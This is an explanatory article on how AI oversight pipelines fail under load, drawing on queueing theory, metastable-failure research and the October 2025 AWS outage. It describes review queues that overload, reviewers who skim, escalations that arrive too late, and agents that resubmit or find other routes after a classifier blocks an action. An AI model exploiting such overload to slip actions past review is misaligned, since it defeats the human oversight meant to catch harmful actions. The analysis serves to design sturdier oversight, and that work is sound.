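# Metastable failure in AI oversight: review queues, monitors and escalation paths that pass tests and fail at scale

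## How oversight pipelines work, how queues grow, and what a metastable failure is

An AI oversight pipeline is the chain of automated monitors, human review queues and escalation paths that an organisation uses to check what its AI systems do. These pipelines matter most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as editing code or changing customer records. A monitor flags some of an agent's actions, people review the flags, and the reviewers pass serious cases to someone with more authority. Each stage has limited capacity, and the human stages usually have the least.

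A metastable failure is an overload that begins with a temporary shock and continues after the shock ends because the system's own feedback sustains it. The term comes from distributed-systems engineering, which deals with services that run on many machines at once, and engineers have documented the pattern in cloud services. Whether a pipeline of monitors and reviewers can fail in the same way is a newer question. The answer depends on how fast cases arrive, how fast people can decide them, and how delay affects both rates.

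### From a flagged action to a decision

If a coding agent tidying up a company's test environment issues a command to delete a database, the first check on that command is automatic. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before human response in the company's internal monitoring: activation probes (small classifiers that read signals inside the model), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Simpler pipelines have one monitor and then a person.

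Engineers distinguish throughput, all the work a system completes, from goodput, the useful part of that work. For the monitor, goodput means flagging the deletion while someone can still stop it, and not flagging the hundreds of harmless commands around it. A monitor that flags everything has high throughput but almost no goodput, because the next stage must still separate the harmful commands from the harmless ones. A monitor's false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, therefore strongly affects the workload of the people who review its flags.

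The flag now joins a queue. In some pipelines the command waits for approval, and in others the agent carries on and a person checks the record afterwards. The reviewer opens the case, reads the agent's instructions, works out what the command would delete, and approves or refuses. Goodput at this step is the number of reviews finished in time and with enough scrutiny to catch a fault. Approvals per hour measure only speed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends tracking approvals per hour together with the age of the queue, the time spent on each case, how often reviewers override the agent, and how often they catch seeded errors, which are known-bad cases that a tester slips into the stream. The catch rate for seeded errors is the closest of these to a direct measure of scrutiny.

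Scrutiny is also the easiest thing to lose when cases pile up. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if every action gets the same depth of human review, the burden grows with the number of actions until reviewers skim, the queue stalls or the team weakens the gate. Each case also uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) does not treat the reviewer as a fixed check. A reviewer who skims can approve the deletion in ten seconds, and the only visible effect will be a shorter queue.

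Suppose the reviewer does look properly, cannot tell whether anyone still uses the database, and escalates to the engineer responsible for it. That engineer needs the authority to stop the agent or undo what it did, and must answer in time. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, calls an escalation ineffective if the expected wait exceeds the action's reversibility window, the time within which someone can still undo the action at acceptable cost. If the agent has already deleted the database and the company keeps backups for 24 hours, an answer after 30 hours adds to throughput but not to goodput. The pipeline also needs a rule for when nobody answers in time. It can fail closed, which blocks the action, or fail open, which lets it proceed.

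This gap can be extreme in software. *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, a blog post by Amazon Web Services engineer Marc Brooker, describes a service whose queues are so long that its clients give up before they get a response. The service still completes requests at full speed, but its goodput is zero because nobody is waiting for the results.

### Arrival rate, service rate and the length of the wait

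Three quantities describe the simplest review queue. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of cases that arrive per hour. The service rate, μ, is the number the reviewer can decide per hour when there is always a case to work on. Utilisation, ρ, is λ divided by μ, so a reviewer who can decide ten cases an hour and receives nine has a utilisation of 90%. At 100% or more, cases arrive at least as fast as the reviewer can decide them, and the average wait grows without limit.

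Little's law connects the length of a queue to the time that cases spend in it:

L = λ × W

Here L is the average number of cases in the system, counting the one under review, and W is the average time a case spends there, from arrival to decision. If nine cases arrive each hour and each spends an hour in the system, nine cases are in the system on average. The law holds for almost any queue in a steady state, regardless of the pattern of arrivals or how much the cases differ. A manager who knows two of the quantities can work out the third.

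Little's law does not give the wait itself. For that, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model people who review AI output as a single server with randomly timed arrivals, and apply a standard result of queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. The average wait before a review starts is a product of three factors:

wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average review time

The first factor measures congestion. The second measures how much review times vary. In it, c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average, so it is zero if every case takes equally long. In the textbook case of exponentially distributed review times, c² and the second factor both equal 1, and the average time from arrival to decision is 1 / (μ − λ). The table applies this to a single reviewer who averages six minutes a case, or ten cases an hour.

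| Cases arriving per hour | Utilisation | Average time from arrival to decision | Average number of cases in the system | Average time if every case takes exactly six minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 | 9 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 | 18 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 60 minutes | 9 | 33 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 120 minutes | 19 | 63 minutes |

For a reviewer who can handle ten cases an hour, going from five arrivals an hour to nine adds 80% to the work and multiplies the delay by five. Going from nine to 9.5 doubles the delay again. Delay rises this steeply because arrivals bunch by chance and a reviewer cannot save idle time for later. The backlog from a bunch shrinks at the service rate minus the arrival rate. At five arrivals an hour, that difference is five cases an hour, so a chance surplus of five takes about an hour to clear. At 9.5, the difference is half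 a case an hour, so the same surplus takes about ten hours, and another bunch will probably arrive before it has cleared. At the same utilisation, cases wait less when several reviewers share one queue, but waits still rise steeply near full capacity.

Delays also grow when cases vary more in length. If most flags take a minute or two but a few need long investigations, so that c² is 4 while the average stays at six minutes, the average time to a decision at nine arrivals an hour rises from 60 minutes to 141. Bartolucci and Vivo expect AI assistance to make task times more uneven in this way, because a fast first draft lowers the average human time per task while an occasional missed error leads to time-consuming rework. They use the term "variance wedge" for the result, in which the queue gets longer even though the average task gets quicker.

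The formula assumes the reviewer's habits are fixed, but Bartolucci and Vivo's second result is that a rational reviewer would change them as the queue grows. Time spent on one case delays all the cases behind it, so the reviewer does better to check only the riskier outputs, and to check those less thoroughly. More errors then escape, and some return as new work. In the classical model of a queue with such feedback, a reviewer who receives eight new cases an hour and sees 5% of decisions come back has a total load of about 8.4 cases an hour. If hurried reviewing raises that share to 20%, the load rises to ten, the most this reviewer can handle. Hurrying also shortens each review, so the queue could end up longer or shorter depending on which effect is larger. Bartolucci and Vivo derived this mechanism mathematically and did not observe it in a team of reviewers.

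### When an overload outlasts its cause

A long queue can be a sign of ordinary overload rather than a metastable failure. Suppose agents send eight cases an hour to a reviewer who can decide ten, and the reviewer is away for eight hours. When the reviewer returns, 64 cases are waiting. The backlog then shrinks by two cases an hour and is gone after 32 hours of continuous work. Ordinary overload can last a long time and do harm, but the queue drains once the load is back below capacity.

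In a variation on this example, the agents resubmit any request once if it has gone unanswered for four hours, and the reviewer cannot tell a copy from an original. When the reviewer returns, at least 64 cases, more than six hours of work, are ahead of any new request, so every new request will produce a copy. Soon sixteen cases an hour are arriving, and the reviewer can clear only ten. The backlog and the waits keep growing, so the agents keep sending copies, even though the reviewer is back at work and the agents have no more to do than they had the day before.

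*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern and introduced a framework for describing it. The trigger is the temporary event that first overloads the system, here the reviewer's absence. The sustaining loop is the feedback that keeps the system overloaded, here the resubmissions. The definition covers systems whose load comes from outside and does not adjust itself. This condition holds when agents keep submitting requests regardless of the state of the queue. Bronson and colleagues regard the loop as the root cause, because many triggers can lead to the same bad state. A sick reviewer, a burst of false alarms or a network fault could each have started the backlog, and guarding against one would leave the other two.

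The framework has three states, which Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, restate and refine:

- In the **stable state** the load is low enough for the system to recover by itself from any temporary overload. With four original requests an hour, the absent reviewer would do no lasting harm: even doubled, the load is eight, and the reviewer catches up.
- In the **vulnerable state** the system handles its load well as long as nothing goes wrong, but a trigger can tip it over. Eight requests an hour is such a load.
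- In the **metastable failure state** the system is overloaded, does very little useful work, and stays that way after the trigger has gone.

The boundary between the first two is the stable threshold, which Huang and colleagues define as normal capacity divided by the largest amplification the loop can produce. Above that threshold, the closer the normal load is to capacity, the smaller the shock needed to overload the system. The longer the shock lasts, the further the loop has run by the time someone removes the shock. Huang and colleagues also widened the range of triggers and loops, so that either can add load or reduce capacity. Duplicate requests amplify the workload, while a reviewer who is exhausted by the backlog and decides fewer cases an hour would be an example of capacity degradation.

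Operators run systems in the vulnerable state because it is more efficient. The standard example is a database that can serve 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, a fast store of recent answers, that can handle 90% of requests, so the system can now serve 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests a second go to a database that can handle only 300. Requests time out before their answers can be stored in the cache, so the cache stays empty and the database stays overloaded. Keeping the load below 300 requests a second would prevent this, but the operator would lose the tenfold gain in capacity that the cache was installed to provide.

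The same arithmetic applies to an automated filter in front of human reviewers. If the filter clears 90% of an agent fleet's actions, reviewers who can handle 300 cases a day can oversee 3,000 actions a day. A faulty update that made the filter flag everything would then send them ten times as many cases as they can handle. On its own, this would be ordinary overload, which would end once someone repaired the filter and cleared the backlog. It could become metastable if the filter also depended on the reviewers, for instance by learning from their recent verdicts which actions are safe.

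*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) represents a system as queues that pass units of work to each other in rounds, and proves that a metastable state requires feedback, meaning that some quantity depends, directly or through others, on its own earlier value. Feedback alone is not sufficient. A plain queue has feedback, because work left over from one round is still there in the next, but it has no metastable states. In the paper's example, a server completes three requests per round, and up to three retransmissions per round go out whenever more than four requests are waiting. The queue empties after a spike of eight requests, but after a spike of ten it never does, even if no new requests arrive, because three retransmissions replace the three requests that the server completes in each round.

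Metastable failure also differs from cascading failure, in which a fault spreads from one component to the next, as when a server stops, its neighbours take over its traffic and they stop too. Metastability describes whether a failure persists rather than where it spreads. The two can occur together, and cascading overload sustained two of the outages that Huang and colleagues collected. But a cascade can end as soon as the first server is repaired, and a metastable failure can be confined to a single service or, in principle, a single reviewer.

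In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) object to defining metastable failure as self-sustaining overload, which they argue is only a symptom. In their view, the fault lies in components whose attempts to recover destabilise one another. For example, clients retry to get an answer, and the server spends its time acknowledging retries of requests it has already served. They also describe an incident at a large gaming platform where the failure appeared as oscillation in the number of active servers. A review queue that cannot catch up still fits the older definition, so their argument matters more for the remedy. In their analysis of a retry storm, a server that handled original requests before retries would escape the failure without turning any client away.

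### How common the pattern is in software

Bronson and colleagues drew their examples from experience of operating large systems and gave no figures on frequency. To find some, Huang and colleagues searched public post-mortems, the reports that companies publish after an outage, for temporary triggers, loops that kept the trouble going, and certain typical repairs. They searched over 600 reports, according to the slides of their USENIX conference talk, and identified 21 metastable failures. An incident inside Twitter, where two of them worked, brought the total to 22, at 11 organisations. These included at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade.

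Retries were the most common sustaining loop, present in more than half of the incidents. The most common remedy was load shedding, which means refusing or dropping some work so that the rest can be completed. Operators used it directly in over 55% of cases. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a bad configuration change or a hidden bug, and around 35% of the incidents involved a spike in load. Many incidents had more than one trigger. Outages most often lasted between four and ten hours. The longest, at IBM, lasted more than three days, and the shortest, at the messaging company Ably, lasted about ten minutes.

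These figures cover only failures that were bad enough for a company to write about in public, so they cannot show how often systems fail this way. The reports often lacked detail, and Huang and colleagues mark several of the 21 cases as only plausible. They also treated load shedding as one of the signs of a metastable failure when they searched, which partly explains how often it appears among the cases they found.

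The Twitter incident is better documented because Huang and colleagues had the internal measurements. It began when engineers ran a peak-load test on a mature service during a busy day. About 48 minutes into the record, the load peaked and the share of successful requests began to fall. Operators started to shed load at 83 minutes and shed more at 106. The load was then more than 20% lower than before the peak, but the queue, whose length the researchers inferred from Little's law, was more than 50% longer, and requests were still failing. Garbage collection, the process by which a program frees memory it no longer needs, kept the failure going. The longer queue filled more memory, which led to more garbage collection, which took processing time away from requests and made the queue longer still. The service recovered only when operators restarted it.

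Operators also can't always keep a system out of the vulnerable state by keeping its load low. In the talk *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, Charapko (2024), who co-wrote both the 2021 framework and the survey, calls avoiding that state a naive and sometimes impossible solution. Brooker adds that routine management can push a system further into it. A team that watches its daily error rate will see the rate fall when it adds retries and will conclude that the service is more reliable, but the same retries can turn the next small outage into a lasting one.

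Brooker's one criticism of Bronson and colleagues is that their paper "overstates its case for novelty". Brooker writes that such failures were already well known in control systems, health care and operations research, and the organisational part of the argument echoes the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who described how economic pressure moves a system towards the edge of acceptable performance. Huang and colleagues concede that the phenomenon is old, but credit the 2021 paper with bringing retry storms, death spirals and persistent congestion under one description. The criticism is useful for AI oversight, because if hospitals and other staffed services have long known the pattern, then it does not depend on servers, timeouts or anything else specific to software, and the evidence on queues handled by people is older and larger than the literature that uses the word "metastable". However,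 Brooker gives no cases from these fields, so their own studies are needed to judge how closely a tired reviewer resembles an overloaded server.

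## A simulated server that stays overloaded at half its capacity

A simulation can isolate the cause of a metastable failure better than an outage report can, because the experimenter sets every quantity and can repeat a run with only one changed. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates about the simplest service that can fail this way. One server handles 10 requests a second, and a client normally sends it 5. If the client has no answer after 5 seconds, it resends the request, up to five times. Requests wait in a queue of limited length, and the server drops any that arrive when it is full.

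Each run simulates 45 minutes. The client sends its normal 5 requests a second, half the server's capacity, for the first five minutes, then 15 a second for ten minutes, then 5 a second again for the remaining 30. Isaacs and colleagues found that the server recovered after the surge when the queue was limited to 35 requests, but with a limit of 150 it was still overloaded at the end of the run, 30 minutes after the surge ended.

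Isaacs and colleagues do not work through the reason, but simple arithmetic, ignoring chance variation, explains it. The server handles 10 requests a second, so a request that joins a full queue of 150 waits 15 seconds. The client waits only 5 seconds, so by the time the server finishes a request, the client has given up on it and sent another copy, and goodput is close to zero. Retries can turn 5 original requests a second into 30 attempts a second, and 10 are enough to keep the queue full.

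A full queue of 35 means a wait of 3.5 seconds, so every request that enters the queue is answered in time and the client doesn't resend it. Once the surge and any retries left over from it have passed, the queue empties within seconds. The short limit acts as automatic load shedding, with the server dropping at least one attempt in three during the surge. The long queue prevents very little of this loss, because it has room for only 115 more requests and the server must drop the excess once it fills.

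The tipping point lies between the two limits. Isaacs and colleagues track the length of the queue and the number of requests waiting to be retried, which queueing theorists describe as being in orbit. At the normal load, the system tends to drift back towards an empty queue until about 40 requests are queueing and at least 30 are in orbit. Beyond that point, it tends to drift towards a longer queue and more retries. A queue limited to 35 requests cannot reach the tipping point.

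### The load at which recovery is certain

Measured in units of work per second, the stable threshold of Huang and colleagues is:

stable threshold = C / (A × D)

Here C is the normal capacity, A is the maximum work amplification (the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load), and D is the maximum capacity degradation (the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity). Once the trigger is gone, the load is at most the normal load times A, and the capacity is at least C divided by D. If the normal load is below the threshold, the maximum load is smaller than the minimum capacity, so the backlog must shrink.

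For the simulated server, C is 10. One original request and five retries make six attempts, so A is 6. The server does not slow down under load, so D is 1. The threshold is therefore about 1.7 requests a second, and a server that receives 5 is in the vulnerable state. The same division gives the threshold for other retry rules:

| Retries allowed per request | Largest work amplification | Stable threshold, in requests a second | Threshold as a share of capacity |
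|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 3.3 | 33% |
| 5 | 6 | 1.7 | 17% |
| No limit | No limit | 0 | 0% |

Even a single retry per request puts a server running at half its capacity on the threshold where it can stay overloaded. Huang and colleagues note that with no limit on retries, no load is low enough to guarantee recovery.

The condition is sufficient for recovery but not necessary. The server with the queue limit of 35 recovers at 5 requests a second, three times the threshold. The formula allows for every request using all six attempts, which the short queue prevents. Neither the queue limit nor the timeout appears in the formula, and Huang and colleagues do not assume their bounds are tight. An operator who treated the threshold as a limit on normal load would leave five-sixths of this server idle, and a manager who used the formula to decide how many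 reviewers to employ would likewise leave reviewers idle.

Some systems do run at such low loads. The database cluster behind Ably's ten-minute outage was using 10% to 30% of its capacity. Despite a large trigger and strong amplification, it recovered by itself once the trigger was gone.

### How long a trigger may last

For loads above the threshold, Huang and colleagues prove that a trigger can do lasting harm only if it is at least as large as the spare capacity, which for the simulated server is 5 requests a second. The surge adds 10. They also prove that no metastable failure can follow as long as:

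A(t) × D(t) < C / normal load

In this condition, t is how long the trigger keeps the system overloaded, and A(t) and D(t) are the highest values amplification and degradation can reach as a result. Both start at 1 and grow towards A and D as the trigger continues. For a server at half its capacity, the right-hand side is 2, so the server is certain to recover if the trigger ends before retries can double the load.

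A rough calculation suggests that this leaves very little time on the simulated server. During the surge the queue grows by 5 requests a second, so after ten seconds it holds 50, which is five seconds of work. Requests that arrive later will time out. A surge of less than ten seconds should therefore cause almost no retries, whereas the surge in the experiment lasted 600 seconds. Retries also start five seconds after the requests that cause them. A request that joins the queue 12 seconds into the surge times out at 17 seconds, so a 14-second surge would produce its first retries only after the load had returned to normal, and an operator watching the retry rate would see nothing wrong until then.

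Huang and colleagues tested how sharp the boundary can be on a real database, MongoDB, running on three machines. Clients made about 6,200 successful requests a second, with a timeout of 3 seconds and up to four retries. The trigger was a temporary cut in the main machine's processing power. The database recovered from a 78% cut lasting ten seconds and an 80% cut lasting nine, but not from an 80% cut lasting ten. After that last cut, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second, three times the normal rate, and successful requests fell by about 90%. The team ran the workloads for 500 seconds to rule out a late recovery. When they reduced the load by about 30%, the database recovered from the same ten-second trigger.

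A difference of one second, or of two percentage points of processing power, determined whether the server recovered or stayed overloaded. An operator could not have calculated this threshold from the theorem, because it gives no formula for A(t), which depends on timeouts, queues and client behaviour. Operators have to find the threshold by experiment or simulation.

A wrong diagnosis can also shrink the stable region. When Amazon's SimpleDB database service was overloaded in June 2014, its storage servers retried their calls to a central locking service several times and then took themselves out of service. Huang and colleagues report that engineers blamed the failed recovery on the servers giving up too early, and decided that servers must keep retrying. Unlimited retries remove the stable region. In September 2015 a similar failure struck DynamoDB, another Amazon database, whose storage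 nodes kept retrying and greatly increased the load.

### Four levels of analysis

Testing a service under every combination of load, queue limit, timeout and retry rule could in principle reveal its tipping point, but each test is slow and needs staff. Engineers can therefore try only a few combinations, which is one reason tests before release miss these failures. Isaacs and colleagues instead use four levels of analysis, ranging from abstract ones that need little time and staff to realistic ones that need more.

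| Level | What it represents | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | The average behaviour of the queue and the orbit | Seconds |
| Simulation | Individual requests, timers and retries | Minutes |
| Emulation | Real cloud machines and communication software, with a service that only waits instead of doing work | Hours |
| Stress test | The actual service | Hours or more |

A Markov chain is a model in which the probability of each next step depends only on the present state. Here the state is the length of the queue and the size of the orbit. The tipping point near a queue of 40 comes from a diagram of this chain, which a computer can draw in milliseconds. Faster models narrow down the cases that slower ones need to test, so a few dozen simulations can check the predictions of thousands of Markov-chain analyses. When models at neighbouring levels of abstraction disagree, the more abstract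 one needs correcting.

The emulator reproduced the lasting overload with a queue limit of 150, but after the surge, the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher than in the simulator. Isaacs and colleagues were still looking for the reason when they published. The example has no result at the fourth level, a test of the actual system, because it is not a real service. Isaacs and colleagues have applied the method to services at Amazon, and they write that the other levels have little practical value until a test of the actual system confirms their results.

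The Markov chain is the weakest part of the analysis. It replaces exact retry counts and individual timers with averages, and its errors grow as amplification increases. Farahbakhsh and colleagues object in a 2026 paper that systems in metastable failure have memory, which a Markov chain leaves out. Two queues of the same length can behave differently if one holds original requests and the other holds copies of requests that the server has already answered. The simulator tracks individual requests, so researchers can use it to adjust the chain. In a related example with a timeout of 9 seconds, the results matched the simulator best when the chain's timeout was set to about 10.5 seconds.

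### What it means to be stuck

The simulated server failed to recover in 30 minutes, which does not prove that it never would. Researchers have to choose a cutoff, and in another of their experiments Huang and colleagues counted a system as failed if it had not recovered within an hour. Isaacs and colleagues offer a definition that does not depend on the length of the run. Roughly, a Markov chain is metastable if it has two or more separate groups of states, and the shortest expected time to get from one group to another is much longer than the longest expected time to reach one of the groups from any state. For the server, one group has a nearly empty queue and the other a nearly full one. After a surge, the system soon settles into one of these groups and stays there for a very long time.

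Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, make this exact by using escape probabilities. Suppose that a chain has n states, and that a set M of them contains the suspected metastable states, such as "empty" and "full". The chain is metastable with respect to M if:

n × p / q ≤ ρ, where ρ is far below 1

The escape probability of a state in M is the chance that the system, starting there, reaches another state in M before returning. The largest escape probability is p. For states outside M, q is the smallest chance of reaching M before returning to the starting state. The ratio p/q is tiny when the states in M are hard to leave and easy to reach from everywhere else. The definition applies to good and bad states alike, so the healthy state of a vulnerable server is also metastable.

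Alvaro and colleagues then prove that if a chain has k metastable states, the matrix of its transition rates has k eigenvalues close to zero. One of them is exactly zero, and the size of each of the others is approximately 1 divided by the expected time to travel between metastable states. An engineer can therefore estimate the recovery time from the eigenvalues, which is useful because the direct calculation becomes numerically unreliable when a system is close to metastability.

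They also prove that in their model a full queue will eventually drain, with probability 1, even if there is no limit on the number of requests waiting to retry. In the example by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, a spike of ten requests fills a queue for ever. That model has no randomness, whereas in a Markov chain a long enough run of quiet moments will eventually free the server. Draining can still take too long for this guarantee to matter in practice. In an example based on an industrial service, one server receives a request every two seconds and passes it to a second server that can handle 2.8 a second. The original requests use less than a fifth of the second server's capacity. Yet the model's mixing time, roughly the time it needs to forget its starting state, is 10 million seconds, or almost four months. The example allows five retries at the first server and three at the second. If these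 multiply, one request can turn into 24 attempts.

Without retries, the single-server queue has no metastable behaviour, so long delays at a reviewer who is 95% utilised are not in themselves a metastable failure.

Alvaro and colleagues also examine limiting the load after a failure. In their main example, the load is 9.5 requests a second, the capacity is 10, the timeout is 9 seconds and there are three retries. A surge leaves the queue full for at least ten minutes. When they throttled the load to 8 requests a second, the queue cleared quickly. Huang and colleagues recommend shedding load until it is below the stable threshold, which here would be 2.5 requests a second. The cut to 8 was probably enough because the queue was limited to about 100 requests and the server can finish 90 within the timeout, so the queue had to shrink only slightly for answers to arrive in time again. In the first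 example, a full queue holds 150 requests, three times what the server can finish within the timeout, so an operator would probably have to cut the load much further.

These results apply only to retry storms in request-response systems, where a client sends requests to a server and resends any that time out. Alvaro and colleagues expect their definitions to apply to other metastable failures but have not shown that they do. The simulated servers also work at a fixed average speed, so the model does not cover a worker who slows down or grows careless as the queue lengthens.

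### What counts as a retry in oversight

When an AI agent resubmits an action that a check has blocked, it does something similar to a retry. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which an AI classifier checks risky actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent receives the reason for each refusal and usually finds another way to proceed. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If no person is present, the process ends. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the same limits for the version that became the default on several Anthropic plans in August 2026. At one customer, Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a refusal.

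The limit of three consecutive refusals caps the work amplification from any one blocked action, much as a retry limit does. But resubmission differs from a retry storm because the classifier refuses actions that look dangerous, and there is no evident reason for it to refuse more often when it is busy. If overload does not increase refusals, resubmission adds a bounded amount of work, and the added load does not trigger more resubmissions.

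A loop is more likely where agents wait for people. The reviewer in the earlier example decides ten cases an hour, and agents resubmit any request that has gone unanswered for four hours. By the same arithmetic as for the server, agents start sending copies once about 40 cases are waiting, and 64 had built up during the reviewer's absence. A limit of 35 cases would have kept the wait to three and a half hours, too short for agents to resubmit anything in the queue. This calculation is an analogy and is not based on an experiment with a review team.

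Some of the remedies for servers are also harder to apply to reviewers. Farahbakhsh and colleagues point out that limiting retries does not by itself remove metastability, and the simulated server stayed overloaded despite its limit of five. In their model, exponential backoff, in which the client waits longer before each new attempt, does remove it, and an agent could easily follow the same rule. Their other remedy, handling original requests first, would require a reviewer to recognise a resubmitted action, which is difficult if the agent has reworded it or found a different route to the same result. A server with a limited queue can drop a request and leave the client to try again later, but a review queue that turns a case away must either block the action or let it proceed without review.

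## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025, in which recovery work expired before it finished

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in the address system of a single database started an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that lasted more than 14 hours. Engineers repaired the address in under three hours, but the outage continued because other systems that the fault had disrupted did not recover when it ended. In one of Amazon's systems, the queue filled with the system's own attempts to recover, whereas in the simulation a client's retries kept the server's queue full. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* gives the time of each stage in Pacific Daylight Time.

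### An empty address record

The database, DynamoDB, stores data for customers and for many of Amazon's own services. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into the network addresses of machines. Those machines change constantly, so Amazon automates the updates. One program writes plans that list the machines to use, and three copies of a second program apply them. On 19 October one copy fell far behind the others. At 11:48 p.m. it applied a very old plan just as another copy was deleting old plans. Deleting that plan left DynamoDB's name in the Northern Virginia region with no addresses, so nothing could use that name to open a new connection to the database.

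Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?* listed the slow copy among the points Amazon had left unexplained. AWS engineer Craig Howard later explained it in a talk whose transcript Kazuya published as *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The copies take turns by acquiring a lock, and the slow one had failed to get it several times in a row. The automation could not repair the empty record, because each update also had to store a pointer to the plan it replaced, and that plan no longer existed.

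Engineers needed 50 minutes to identify the cause. Howard said hundreds of alarms went off for the responsible team alone. One of them pointed directly at the cause, but the team took 15 minutes to find it among the rest. Many of the team's repair tools also relied on the program that had failed. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) highlights Howard's warning that the habit of adding an alarm after every incident can be harmful during a large one. The team restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., and by 2:40 customers could connect again.

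### Renewals that timed out in the queue

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines called instances, runs them on physical servers called droplets. A system named DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM) holds a lease on each droplet and must check the droplet's state every few minutes to keep it. A droplet without a current lease cannot take new instances. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so they began to fail at 11:48 p.m., and leases gradually expired over the next two and a half hours. Instances that were already running kept working.

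When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., DWFM began re-establishing leases with droplets across the whole fleet. There were so many droplets that attempts timed out before DWFM could complete them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS writes that DWFM "had entered a state of congestive collapse" and could make no progress. Customers who requested new instances got an "insufficient capacity" error, although the actual problem was that droplets lacked valid leases.

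Amazon had no established recovery procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several measures, and at 4:14 a.m., 109 minutes after the database repair, they throttled incoming work and began restarting selected DWFM hosts. The restarts emptied the queues, which shortened processing times and allowed leases to be completed. By 5:28 a.m. every droplet in the region had a lease. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, load shedding and server restarts also ended the SimpleDB outage of 2014.

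The engineers combined throttling, which limits new work, with restarts, which remove work already in the queue, so it is not possible to tell from the incident how much each measure contributed. Two papers on servers that run language models for AI agents help to separate the effects. Such a server caches text it has already processed. When too many agent sessions are active, they push one another's text out of the cache, so each session takes longer and the sessions pile up.

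*When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sent a server short sessions at four times the base rate for ten minutes. When the burst ended, about 110 sessions were active, 65 of them from the burst. The researchers let those 65 finish on their own in one run and terminated them all in another, with the same base arrivals in both. The server recovered after they terminated the burst sessions, so the paper concludes that these leftover sessions had sustained the failure. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) reports that suspending work already under way ends the degraded state far more reliably than turning new work away. The loop in these servers runs through a cache instead of a timeout, but the results fit Amazon's explanation that emptying the queues let the leases go through.

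DWFM is the closest parallel in infrastructure to an overloaded overseer because its work consists of checks. It confirms that each server is fit to use and normally renews that confirmation every few minutes. A server without a current confirmation gets no new work. The interruption let confirmations lapse across the fleet, so when DWFM resumed work, it had far more checks due at once than it could finish in time.

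### Health checks that removed working machines

Network Manager, the system that sends each new instance the settings it needs to communicate, then received the changes that had been waiting behind DWFM. By 6:21 a.m. its updates were running late, and new instances started without a working network connection. Engineers reduced the load, and update times returned to normal at 10:36 a.m.

Those late settings disrupted Amazon's Network Load Balancer, which spreads traffic across many machines. A separate subsystem regularly tests each machine and takes it out of service if it fails. This subsystem was now testing new machines before their network settings had fully arrived, so healthy machines failed one test, passed the next, and kept leaving and re-entering service. The changing results added load to the subsystem and slowed it down. The delayed checks then triggered automatic failover,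 which withdraws capacity in an entire availability zone (a separate group of data centres within a region). Connections failed where the remaining capacity was too small for an application's traffic.

Amazon's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers switched off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., which brought all the healthy machines back into service and ended the connection errors. They switched it back on at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered.

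The health checks had a high false-positive rate, and an automatic rule acted on their results. From 7:04 a.m., failed checks led to the termination of instances that Lambda, a service for running short programs on demand, needed internally, while EC2 still had trouble launching new ones. In Redshift, Amazon's data-warehouse service, automation tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, and the blocked replacement jobs piled up. Operators restored the last of the affected clusters at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 25 hours after the database repair.

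Amazon's support site had failed earlier, for a different reason, and customers could not open support cases until 2:40 a.m. Amazon had designed the site to bypass a system that supplies account data if that system did not respond successfully. During the outage, the system returned invalid responses, which the site accepted without triggering the bypass, and legitimate customers were locked out.

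### Which stages were metastable failures

A long outage with several stages can contain a metastable failure without being one throughout, so the table applies the definition to each stage.

| Stage | Trigger | Feedback | Did the trouble outlast the trigger? | Metastable failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB's address record | Unlucky timing between two copies of a program | None | Yes, until engineers repaired the record | No, a corrupted record |
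| DWFM | Loss of DynamoDB until 2:25 a.m. | Renewals time out and return to the queue | Yes, with no progress until engineers stepped in | Yes |
| Network Manager | Release of delayed work from 5:28 a.m. | None described | The backlog took about five hours to clear | Ordinary overload is enough to explain it |
| Health checks | Late network settings until 10:36 a.m. | Changing results slow the checks, and slow checks remove capacity | Unknown, because engineers stepped in at 9:36 a.m. | Undetermined |

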